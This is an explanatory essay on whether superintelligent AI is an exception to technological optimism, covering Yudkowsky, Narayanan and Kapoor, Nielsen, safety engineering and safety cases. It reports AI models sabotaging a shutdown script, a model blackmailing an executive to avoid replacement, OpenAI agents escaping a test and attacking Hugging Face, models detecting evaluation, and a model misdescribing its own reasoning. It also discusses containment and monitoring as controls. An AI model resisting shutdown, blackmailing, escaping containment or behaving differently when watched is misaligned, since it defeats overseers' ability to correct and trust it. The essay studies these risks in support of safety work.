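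### Goals, and resistance to correction

Elmore and De Simone, who run the campaign group PauseAI US, write that every technology so far has extended human brains and hands, and that none has had agency. They think even nuclear weapons are a poor comparison for superintelligence, and suggest that a better one is what happened to the Neanderthals when *Homo sapiens* arrived in Europe.

Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, makes an argument that suits a technological optimist. In the 2023 *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, he says that technology generally turns out well because it gets people more of what they want, and most people want good things. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks, could instead get more of what *it* wants, which might be almost anything. He thinks most narrower AI is good and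 that society can handle its problems in the usual way. He worries that campaigners weaken their case when they use arguments that would also have applied to the internet.

Yudkowsky's chapter explains why a machine with goals might resist correction. Someone with a goal usually has a reason to keep it. Yudkowsky says he would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he now prefers that people not die. In the same way, a machine with a mistaken goal would have a reason to stop people from replacing it. Programmers can change the machine's code as long as they are smarter than it is, but a machine smarter than its programmers would probably succeed in stopping them. The reasoning is also hopeful, since a machine with good goals would want to keep them.

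In the chapter, Yudkowsky also warns against inferring motive from ability. His 2006 draft calls this the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but that doesn't mean the future will be full of them. One of his examples is the argument that nobody should build AI because it could wipe out humanity. That argument also has to show that the AI would decide to do so. In the book, he and Soares try to show this by arguing that current training methods don't let developers control which goals a system ends up with.

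In 2025, Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had models solve a series of maths problems and warned them that a script would shut down the computer before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Later that year, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test with an instruction that the shutdown took priority over the maths, and the sabotage disappeared. They concluded that the models had probably misread conflicting instructions and weren't trying to survive.

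Anthropic's researchers gave sixteen models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a model would do this elsewhere. Still, both experiments suggest that a system can obstruct the people in charge even if nobody built it to do so. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's explanation is only partly reassuring, because a much stronger machine that misreads its orders could be as hard to stop as one that is trying to survive.

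### Fast self-improvement

Yudkowsky compares AI self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from the atom as "moonshine". Nine years later, Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago built a reactor by slowly stacking layers of graphite and uranium. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of further splittings that each splitting atom causes. Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. On 2 December 1942 his team pulled out the control rods and the reaction sustained itself.

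Yudkowsky applies this to a machine that rewrites its own code. If each improvement makes *k* further improvements possible, one improvement leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on, counting the first. This equals 1/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1. If *k* is 0.9994, the process stops after about 1,700 improvements. If *k* is 1.0006, it never stops. A tiny change in the machine could therefore make an enormous difference to what happens next, even if its developers had been making slow and steady progress.

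The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that *k* stays constant. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, *k* falls and the process may die out. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no precise calculation, and others, including Hanson, dispute that there would be a hard takeoff, a very rapid jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence.

The best-known evidence on speed comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate. This length doubled about every seven months over six years. "Time Horizon 1.1" (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Progress has become faster, but companies have also spent much more on chips and researchers over the same period, so the measurements don't show how much of the speed comes from AI improving AI.

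### Systems that nobody fully understands

Yudkowsky compared civil engineers with alchemists. Engineers can say that a bridge will hold thirty tons because they choose a design they can analyse and leave a safety margin, without having to predict how every possible structure behaves. Alchemists expected their recipes to produce gold but couldn't say how much, or why the recipes shouldn't turn gold into lead. He feared that AI researchers would build a powerful system by piling up methods that happened to work, then expect it to be friendly with no better reason than the alchemists had. He thought the danger came from researchers wrongly believing that their machine was friendly, not from ignorance alone.

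Modern methods fit this description well. Developers choose a network's structure and training data, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good. Nobody writes the resulting rules, and they are hard to read afterwards. In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced some of the steps inside one of their models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found it added two numbers using one path that estimated the answer and another that worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school, carrying the one. The researchers said their technique gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

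Other technologies have worked before anyone understood them. People took aspirin for more than seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. That ignorance did limited harm because a dose acts on one person in much the same way each time, and doctors could observe its effects. Poor understanding of AI is a serious problem mainly if the AI also becomes very powerful and behaves differently as a result.

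### Generality, and attack against defence

Yudkowsky thinks people underestimate AI because the word "intelligence" makes them picture Einstein instead of the human species. They may then suppose that a gun will always beat a clever mind, forgetting that clever minds invented guns. Humans had almost no natural claws or armour, but beat lions and wolves by inventing weapons. He concludes that AI doesn't belong on a graph of progress in medicine, manufacturing and energy, because AI, unlike a skyscraper, could start doing its own engineering once it is advanced enough. Recent AI fits at least part of this picture. AI Frontiers notes that systems that struggled with basic reasoning two years earlier were by 2025 drafting legal briefs, solving advanced maths problems and diagnosing illnesses at expert level.

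AI's generality is a reason to think it important, but not by itself a reason to fear it, since the same ability that could make a plague could also make a vaccine. Yudkowsky makes this point himself, and adds that AI could be the best solution to other existential risks. He writes that matters would be simple if AI were "a pure liability".

The worry that attack might develop faster than defence began with technologies other than AI. Yudkowsky raised it about nanotechnology, pointing out that people invented guns centuries before bulletproof vests and that no shield can stop a nuclear explosion. Bostrom thought that building a destructive microscopic robot that copies itself would be much easier than building a worldwide defence against it. He also described an accident in which Australian researchers, trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice, produced a mousepox virus that killed every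 unvaccinated mouse and half the vaccinated ones.

The evidence on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more is mixed. In August 2025, in the final of a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted in software and repaired 43. That November, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work of a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. The question matters much more to people who fear what others will do with AI than to people who fear losing control of a superintelligence, since in the second case no one would have a comparable machine for defence.

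### Nuclear weapons, pathogens, nanotechnology and electricity

The table compares superintelligence, as its critics describe it, with three other dangerous technologies and one that nobody wants to ban.

| | Superintelligence | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Self-replicating nanotechnology | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could cause extinction | Yes, if critics are right | Uncertain: depends on the climate after a full-scale war | Possibly | Yes, if anyone can build it | No |
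| No second try | Yes, if it escapes control | No for one bomb, perhaps for a full-scale war | Depends on how far it spreads first | Depends on built-in safeguards | No |
| Pursues goals and may resist correction | Yes | No | No, though it can evolve resistance to drugs | No, unless AI directs it | No |
| Improves itself quickly | Possibly | No: a chain reaction grows but learns nothing | No: it mutates without design | No: it only copies itself | No |
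| Makers don't fully understand it | Yes | No | Partly | No, if engineers design every part | At first |
| Useful for nearly everything | Yes | No | No | Yes, for making physical things | Yes |
| Attack outruns defence | Disputed | Yes | Often | Probably | No |

AI is unique only in having goals and improving itself, and nearly unique in how little its makers understand it. Electricity is also general-purpose, so generality can't justify an exception for AI. Extinction and the lack of a second chance, the dangers most people would mention first, also apply to self-replicating machines and some pathogens.

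The list of reasons can justify one exception or several. Someone who requires all of them makes an exception only for AI, but then has to explain why extinction matters only when its cause has goals. A virus that killed everyone would be just as bad, though viruses have no goals. It makes more sense to treat goals and self-improvement as reasons to expect an irreversible disaster, and to hold back any technology for which there are strong reasons to expect one. This rule covers AI and a few other technologies.

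Yudkowsky ends the chapter by saying that our species has survived so long only because it had no hydrogen bombs, no laboratories making superviruses and no prospect of nanotechnological war or rogue AI. To keep surviving, he says, it must now reduce each of these risks nearly to zero. He thinks smarter-than-human intelligence is probably the most dangerous of them. His exception for AI is therefore better understood as the largest of several exceptions to his optimism about technology.

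The same criteria apply to any mind much smarter than ours, including an enhanced human's, which creates a difficulty for transhumanists. In the chapter, Yudkowsky admitted that a person whose intelligence had been greatly increased would be a global catastrophic risk. He noted that the brain did not evolve to be upgraded, that small chemical changes can cause madness, and that such a person might build a self-improving AI. He granted that a nice human starts out with the moral complexity that engineers would have to put into a machine, but pointed out that engineers could also design an AI with safety in mind. He did not assume that either route was safer. By January 2026 he was recommending enhanced humans as the more cautious choice, but the criteria apply to them even if he is right.

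AI could also bring other dangers closer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists bioweapons, drone swarms, nanotechnology and the risk that whoever controls a superintelligence might seize power among the challenges that a rapid rise in machine intelligence would create. Holding AI back might therefore delay several of these threats.

### Whether "technology" is one category

Holly Elmore, PauseAI US's executive director, argued in July 2023 against the usual optimistic reply that people have always feared new technology and been wrong. She says "technology" covers controlled fire, ploughs, computer viruses, butterfly hair clips and glucose monitors, which have too little in common for anyone to forecast from the whole group. She calls grouping them this way a "bucket error", which means treating several ideas as if they were one. She also says optimists make the group look better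 by leaving out weapons. Governments have banned or restricted nuclear and chemical weapons, and she asks whether the world is any worse for it.

She then suggests other groups that AI might belong to, such as "weapon" or "alien mind", which would produce very different forecasts. She answers the remark that the world has never ended before by pointing out that it has ended for most species that ever lived, and that nobody would be around to count it if it had ended for us. She would rather examine how something smarter than people could harm them than argue about which group it falls into. She thinks past technology has done more good than harm overall.

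The replies under her post accept most of this. One commenter agreed that nobody should treat "technology is good" as a premise, but defended it as a rule of thumb that strong enough evidence can override. He compared it to the rule that lying is bad, which is useful because it makes people look for good reasons before telling a lie that seems harmless. He also thought most people are too pessimistic about new inventions, and that this probably affects how they see AI. He thought AI might bring great wealth and cure ageing, and he hadn't seen a good argument that ordinary business incentives would lead to catastrophe.

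Another commenter replied that AI might be good on balance and still too dangerous to build yet. With a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of a wonderful future, AI would probably be good, but that risk would still be far too high when the stakes are so great and changing course is so hard. The first commenter accepted that the risk was too high and supported safety research and careful regulation. He objected only to calling AI an exception to the rule that technology is good.

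A person can expect AI to be the best invention in history and still think that nobody should build a superintelligence yet, because the usual permission to go ahead with a technology depends on its worst possible outcome as well as its likely one. Elmore's argument shows that the good record of technology in general can't prove that AI is safe, but the reply shows that this record still affects how strong the critics' evidence has to be.

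A third commenter argued that estimates improve with more examples, and that since nobody has an AGI to test, a rational person has to rely on examples from technology as a whole. But more examples improve an estimate only if they resemble the thing being estimated, and ploughs have little in common with a machine that has goals. He also compared developing AI to a bone marrow transplant, which might kill 66% of patients when all of them would die without it. The comparison works if humanity is already dying. Individuals are, and the harm delay does to them is serious, but the species isn't facing certain death this decade.

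### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case against the exception in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and should not treat as a new species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, and expect AI to change the world on a similar scale.

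Part of their argument is that new technology spreads slowly. They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it and from getting people to adopt those products, and they think adoption is slow because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. Factory owners took about forty years to get large gains from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. If AI follows a similar course, there will be many chances to notice mistakes.

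Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that intelligence alone gives a machine power. They argue that humans became powerful through their tools and institutions, and that people will use AI as one more tool. In their view, a system's owners can limit its permissions, monitor it, audit it and build in ways to stop it, rather than hope it has good goals. They think a system that took orders literally enough to destroy the world making paperclips would fail at small tasks before anyone trusted it with large ones. They regard catastrophe from misaligned AI as speculative and think nobody has a sound basis for putting a probability on it. They would rather make society more resilient than keep AI in a few hands, which they fear would concentrate power and create new weak points.

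The essay challenges most of the seven claims, but it doesn't fully answer the argument about the gap. A slow spread of AI through the economy protects people if the danger comes from its use in hospitals and factories, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect the danger to appear as soon as a company has a capable enough machine, possibly before any customers use it. The test on small tasks also works only if a system that behaves well when little is at stake will behave well when a lot is, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. Narayanan and Kapoor know that an AI might only pretend to be safe, but they treat this as an engineering problem that researchers can work on.

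Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, which had published "AI 2027", a scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied in July 2025 with "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology". They argued that people were already adopting AI much faster than earlier technologies, often without waiting for their employers' approval. They also thought companies were giving AI agents broad permissions where Narayanan and Kapoor expected strict limits, and they saw no reason for machine ability to stop near the human level.

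In November 2025 the two sides published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk*, agreeing that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built AGI in a strong sense, and that strong AGI in the near future would not be normal. They still disagree, mainly about whether strong AGI will arrive soon and how much can go wrong before anyone is sure that it has arrived. Someone who makes the exception for AI can accept the "normal" label for most of today's products, as Miles does. In practice, though, it is hard to tell where normal technology ends, because companies build each stronger model with much the same methods as the last.

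### Whether the danger is science itself

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who wrote a popular online textbook on neural networks, asks whether the exception for AI is too narrow. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he describes a personal crisis in which he considered becoming an anti-AI activist and taking his textbook offline. The more he thought about AI, the more he saw science and technology themselves as the basic threat.

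Nielsen reasons that a deeper understanding of nature gives small groups more power to do good and harm. When Anders Behring Breivik murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, the limits of his weapons helped keep the death toll from being higher. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill nearly everyone but lacked the means. Nielsen asks whether people will one day discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple procedure that an ordinary person or small group could use to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. But before anyone understood nuclear physics, hardly anyone would have believed that bringing together two lumps of metal, each light enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city.

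Nielsen thinks superintelligence makes this problem worse in two ways. It could speed up science so that people discover such recipes sooner, and it could become a threat itself. He considers the second danger less fundamental than many advocates do. An entirely obedient superintelligence could still be disastrous in the hands of a cult like Aum Shinrikyo, so he cares most about how much power it gives to whoever directs it, including itself. If he is right, solving the problem of control wouldn't be enough, and anyone who wants to hold back superintelligence "until it can be made safe" would have to count preventing misuse as part of making it safe.

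His view could also add to the list of exceptions. He thinks some recipes might be so hard to defend against that the only protection would be to suppress the branches of science that lead to them. He finds a cheap way of making black holes implausible, but worries about self-copying nanobots. Joy proposed this kind of suppression, called relinquishment, in 2000, and most advocates of the exception want to avoid it. They can answer that nobody has found such a recipe yet, while companies are openly trying to build superintelligence.

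Nielsen acknowledges the main evidence against his own fears, which is that violence between people has gradually fallen over the past four centuries even though science has made individuals much more powerful, because institutions and shared norms have improved too. He says that if superintelligence weren't coming, he would probably leave the wider problem to future generations. He therefore treats AI as the urgent case of a general danger, which is close to making an exception for it. He advocates "coceleration", which means speeding up safety along with capabilities, including kinds of safety that markets won't pay for. He remains an optimist, but compares people who deny the danger to a cancer patient who "chooses optimism" and ignores the diagnosis.

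His argument depends on the claim that recipes for ruin probably exist and that somebody will find them. He admits that he can't prove this, and suspects that physicists and chemists find it easier to believe than economists do because they have a better sense of what matter can do. The proof he could offer is also limited, because any route to extinction that a person can describe in detail didn't take superhuman intelligence to find, and a careful person who found one would hesitate to publish it.

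## Engineering prudence as the answer to the charge of hubris

Some advocates say that nobody should build a superintelligence yet, the same conclusion reached by someone who thinks humans have no business making minds. The advocates explain the difference by distinguishing acts that are wrong in themselves from acts that are wrong because the person would do them badly. Robbing a grave is wrong however skilled the robber is, while removing someone's appendix is wrong if the person doing it never studied medicine and admirable if she is a surgeon.

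On the transgression view, building a superintelligence is wrong in itself, even if the machine cures every disease and harms nobody. Some religious and humanist critics believe something close to this. On the botched-execution view, a safe superintelligence would be a triumph, and the fault lies in building one without knowing how to make it safe.

Two people who both want companies to stop today may disagree about why, and asking how they would feel if the machine worked can reveal the difference. Someone who objects because she expects the work to be botched should be delighted, and she should be able to describe evidence that would make her willing to go ahead.

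Anyone who holds the botched-execution view has to judge builders by what the builders know when they act, because results depend partly on luck. A company that built a superintelligence blindly and happened to get a friendly one would still have been reckless, like a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone.

### Hubris in the old stories

In his history of transhumanist thought, Bostrom describes hubris as the idea that "some ambitions are off-limits and will backfire if pursued". This idea combines a moral claim with a prediction. Technological optimists who make an exception for AI accept the prediction about a superintelligence built with present methods but reject the moral claim.

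In the stories he lists, things go wrong for different reasons. Prometheus's fire worked, and Bostrom says the theft permanently improved the human condition. Prometheus suffered only because Zeus punished him. Daedalus's wings also worked, until his son Icarus ignored a warning and flew so close to the sun that the wax melted. An engineer could read that as an accident caused by exceeding the design limits. In the story of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, the apprentice brings a broom to life to fetch water and can't make it stop, because he lacks the skill to do what his master does routinely. This story fits the advocates' worry best, although AI developers have no master who could step in if they lost control.

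Bostrom also describes how the legend of the golem, a figure that Jewish mystics brought to life from inanimate matter, changed over time. In the early stories, having a golem was the ultimate sign of wisdom and holiness. In later ones, the mystics who made golems were overreaching, and they suffered for their blasphemy.

Yudkowsky's moral views leave no room for forbidden ambitions. He has described transhumanism as ordinary humanism without the special cases. If it is good to pull a six-year-old off a railway line and to cure a sick 45-year-old, he thinks it is also good to save someone aged 95 or 150, whether with a stretcher, penicillin, gene therapy or a nanotechnology not yet invented. He couldn't consistently add that thinking machines are off limits. His objection to superintelligence has to follow from the same rule, and it does if he is right that such a machine would kill everyone,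 because that is the worst possible outcome for someone who thinks every life is worth saving.

### Yudkowsky's account of his own mistake

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky describes looking back in late 2002 at his AI proposals from 1997 and realising that, "insofar as they were coherent enough to talk about", they would have killed everyone.

Yudkowsky begins with another would-be AI builder, whom he had persuaded to take safety seriously. The man called himself a villain who had almost destroyed the world through carelessness. Yudkowsky thought this reaction was a trap, and writes that saying the same of himself would have been too prideful, because it would have confirmed his importance just when he needed humbling. He also rejected the excuse that he hadn't come close because he had never written the code. He had intended, as he puts it, to build the gun, load it,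 put it to his head and pull the trigger.

After refusing to play the repentant villain, he decided he had to stop and say "I'm not ready" and "I don't know how to do this yet". The "yet" implies that he objected to building AI badly rather than to building it at all, since nobody becomes ready to commit a sacrilege. He says this was hard to say because AI researchers and their audiences respected people who had code, or at least a company about to write some, and had no category for a person who meant to build a general AI, knew he couldn't, and was working on what he didn't understand.

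He gives another reason for the delay. He had always worn a seat belt, but he believed that the Future was indestructible. Even after he accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, he thought that if people survived long enough to reach the Singularity, it would be too smart to go wrong. He later realized that a project could have good intentions, follow correct scientific procedure and be the best one available, and still not be safe. He compares his old plans to walking over ground that may contain a landmine, and says he should have said, "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

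In a hubris story, a god or a moral order punishes an offence, so the disaster shows that the ambition was wrong. Yudkowsky writes that Nature was allowed to kill him, which sounds a little like a myth, but his Nature, like a landmine, is indifferent to what people deserve. It would kill a modest researcher with a bad design as readily as an arrogant one.

The essay still gives critics some support, and it reads like a conversion story. Yudkowsky writes that his "childhood technophilia finally broke". He stopped trusting that progress would turn out well by itself, but he kept his goals, and five years later he was still arguing for healthy lives with no upper limit on their length. He also confesses to hubris in the everyday sense of thinking you know more than you do, having spent six years refusing to revise his plans. He could accuse AI companies of the same fault without believing that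 they had offended a god.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked whether the same reasoning would have delayed the water wheel, since any invention might lead to ruin and nobody can prove that anything is perfectly safe. Yudkowsky's answer has to be that disaster is more likely with AI. The essay describes "the smallness of the target in the search space", meaning that only a tiny fraction of possible designs would be friendly, so a builder who is guessing will almost certainly miss. Nobody has a comparable reason to fear water wheels. But the commenter was right about the wording, because "know positively" is a stricter standard than engineers use when they accept small risks, as they do all the time.

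### Bridges, reactors and rockets

Stuart Russell thinks safety should be part of what AI researchers mean by AI. He has remarked that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down"; they just call it "building bridges." In 2014 he compared AI safety to containment in nuclear fusion research, which is one of that field's main problems, and nobody thinks the researchers working on it are hostile to fusion. He has also compared AI with nuclear power plants, whose operators must convince a regulator that a serious accident is extremely unlikely before they switch the reactor on.

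Russell later distinguished making AI safe from making safe AI. A company that tries to make AI safe first trains a powerful system and then looks for bad behaviour to correct. Making safe AI means choosing a kind of system whose safety its designers can demonstrate from the way it works. Bridge builders take the second approach, which is why Yudkowsky contrasted them with alchemists.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, says that what critics call scaremongering is "safety engineering". In a 2018 TED talk, he pointed out that NASA worked through everything that could go wrong before it put astronauts on top of explosive fuel tanks and sent them where nobody could help them. He argued that this careful thinking made the Moon landing succeed.

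Tegmark has also tried to imitate the physicists who built the first atomic bomb. Before the test in 1945, they calculated whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly would have refused to go on if the odds had been worse than about three in a million. In 2025 Tegmark told the Guardian that he had made a similar calculation for highly advanced AI and found a 90% chance that it would threaten humanity's existence. His estimate deserves less trust than the physicists' because they could use measurements of how atomic nuclei react, whereas he had to choose a mathematical model of how well people could oversee a machine smarter than they are, which nobody has observed. Even so, a company that wants to go ahead has no better calculation giving a lower number.

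### Careful building or refusal to build

Engineers learned to build safe bridges partly from bridges that collapsed. In 1907 the unfinished Quebec Bridge fell and killed 75 workers, after its engineers had underestimated the weight of the steel. In 1916 the central span of its replacement fell into the river while workers were lifting it. The replacement opened the following year and is still in use. Tegmark's example, the Apollo program, has a similar history. Three astronauts died in a fire during a ground rehearsal in January 1967, and NASA redesigned the cabin before it sent anyone to the Moon.

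Engineers turned past failures into codes and standard tests. AI has no equivalent codes or tests for superintelligence. Its existing codes are at an early stage, its tests apply to systems weaker than the ones people fear, and its accidents so far have been small enough to survive. If advocates are right that nobody would get a second try, the field can't learn to make superintelligence safe by failing and then fixing what went wrong.

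The engineering analogy supports building today's systems carefully, since people can study their failures, but it supports refusing to build a superintelligence for now. A competent engineer who can't calculate whether a bridge will stand doesn't build it to find out, especially when the whole town would be standing on it. She isn't opposed to bridges, and she will build this one once she can do the calculation.

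The difficulty is learning how to do the calculation. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, commented on Yudkowsky's essay that people who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. The history of engineering supports his view, since people built bridges for thousands of years before they had a theory of structures. Yudkowsky replied that safety couldn't be a separate part added to a finished design. In his view, research on Friendly AI is AI research that rules out unstable designs from the start. This is close to Russell's point about making safe AI, but it doesn't explain how to check such a design without building anything.

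Engineers can learn a lot before the real test. They put scale models in wind tunnels, and Fermi calculated in advance the layer at which his reactor would go critical. These methods work because theory connects the small case to the large one. AI researchers can study weak systems, but they have no theory for predicting from them how a superintelligence would behave. The analogy gives advocates a sensible standard, but no method for meeting it. If no such method exists, a halt based on the botched-execution view could last as long as one based on the transgression view.

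### Safety cases

Writing a safety case is a standard way for safety engineers to show that they know what they are doing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on how developers of the most capable AI models could adopt the practice, defines a safety case as an explanation of why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. This requirement is more realistic than certainty that the system is safe. It also puts the burden of proof on the builder, the reverse of More's proactionary principle.

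The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Like building codes, safety cases often spread after disasters. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the official inquiry recommended them for the offshore industry, and British regulations soon required them.

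For AI, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, proposed four kinds of argument that a developer could make:

- The system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, for example because it fails every test of the skills it would need.
- The system might be capable of it, but the controls around it are strong enough to prevent it.
- The system could cause a catastrophe despite the controls, but there is good evidence that it won't try.
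- If AI becomes much more powerful than it is now, developers can rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned their trust.

The easiest way to argue that an AI system is safe is to show that it is incapable of serious harm, but a superintelligence is by definition capable of it. Arguments that rely on controls become less convincing as the system gets better than its guards at finding flaws in them. The two remaining options are evidence about what the system will do and the judgment of AI advisers. Producing that evidence is the unsolved problem of alignment, and someone would first have to show that the advisers are trustworthy.

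Safety cases can also fail in ordinary engineering. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case was full of errors, and that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for thirty years. A company that has spent billions on a model would be under at least as much pressure to find it safe.

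Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance and law at the University of York, think the safety cases AI researchers have proposed so far have significant limitations compared with established practice in other fields. This matters for the engineering analogy because an AI safety case can be much worse than the safety cases nuclear operators write, despite the shared name.

### What OpenAI has adopted

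AI companies had begun to use the idea before 2026. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison posted on LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's commitment to write an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that contained this commitment.

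OpenAI went further after its own agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

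Several of the guidelines resemble normal engineering practice. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists tamper-proof records of what agents do, repeated attempts to break the company's own containment, and live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. Under the guidelines, developers should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a threshold at which that awareness blocks the run. Bridge inspectors don't need this rule, because a bridge carries the same weight whether or not an inspector is watching.

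卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, describes the rules that people must follow. Someone from another team looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The dissent is a good defence against the complacency that Haddon-Cave found, although everyone with a veto works for the company. Auditors and an internal oversight committee would have access to the documents, but the company doesn't need permission from an outside regulator, as it would for a reactor.

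The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the deployment of finished models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. It had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and said the new requirements slowed its releases. It also wrote that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training, so it depends heavily on isolating the models and cutting them off from the internet. In Clymer's terms, this is mainly an argument from controls, which holds only as long as the models can't escape the company's containment.

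Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, says in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that he doesn't know whether OpenAI's plan would be enough. But he thinks carrying it out in full would put the company "miles ahead" of where things stood. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, which might eventually produce something like a building code.

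OpenAI has come close to the advocates' own formula on self-improving AI. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company's view that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". But Yudkowsky would stop building stronger models now, while OpenAI intends to continue and produce better evidence along the way.

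Engineers can test a bridge using agreed units of load, but it isn't clear that anyone can measure when a model has become too strong for its development to continue. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Companies would prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. Their main suggested measure is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next words of a text, together with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their scores and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

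Altman and Brockman also argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities grew far beyond what people can understand, and that society should decide how far to let machines surpass us. This complicates the view that the danger lies in botched execution, because a company could do everything right by its own standards and still leave people unable to follow or correct what its machine was doing. An advocate can reply that losing control is a safety failure, which any safe design must prevent. But then the advocate has to say how much control people need to keep, and engineers can't settle that by calculation.

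## Developing protective technology first instead of prohibiting invention

When an invention looks dangerous, most technological optimists would rather first develop whatever would make it safe than give it up. Bostrom called this approach differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones without stopping technology as a whole. He proposed it in 2002, soon after a quarrel between transhumanists and Bill Joy, who wanted people to abandon some lines of research altogether.

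### Joy's call for relinquishment

In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (Wired, April 2000), Joy worried that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines, might copy themselves. He also expected these technologies to be harder to contain than nuclear weapons. Governments had developed those weapons in their own laboratories, but companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and a person might one day need only knowledge to misuse them.

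Joy considered building defences but rejected the idea in favour of relinquishment, which he described as "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Eric Drexler had suggested a nanotechnological immune system that would protect living things from dangerous self-copying machines. Joy objected that nothing could stop this system from attacking living things, as a human immune system sometimes attacks its own body. He thought shields against engineered organisms and robots would arrive too late or be as dangerous as the threats.

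Joy took hope from the example of biological weapons, which the United States had stopped developing without waiting for other countries, and which an international convention banned in 1972. He wanted similar inspections for the new technologies, on a much larger scale, and a code of ethics that would encourage scientists to report violations. He admitted that people would resist losing privacy and trade secrets.

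The American renunciation of biological weapons is a weaker precedent for relinquishment than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and secretly built a huge biological weapons programme anyway. The United States could also easily do without the weapons, whereas relinquishing genetics would mean giving up medicines. Joy didn't object to every use of the technology (he thought rice with added vitamin A was probably a good thing), but fear of extinction wasn't his only objection. He also praised his grandmother, a nurse, for her sense of "the order of life" and the need to respect it. A technological optimist could share his fear without believing in such an order.

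### The transhumanists' replies

In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), Max More called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons even though they are fairly easy to detect, so he saw no chance that six billion people would agree to forgo technologies that could bring health, wealth and military power. He argued that if responsible people gave them up, only irresponsible people would have them. He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and work on defences at the same time.

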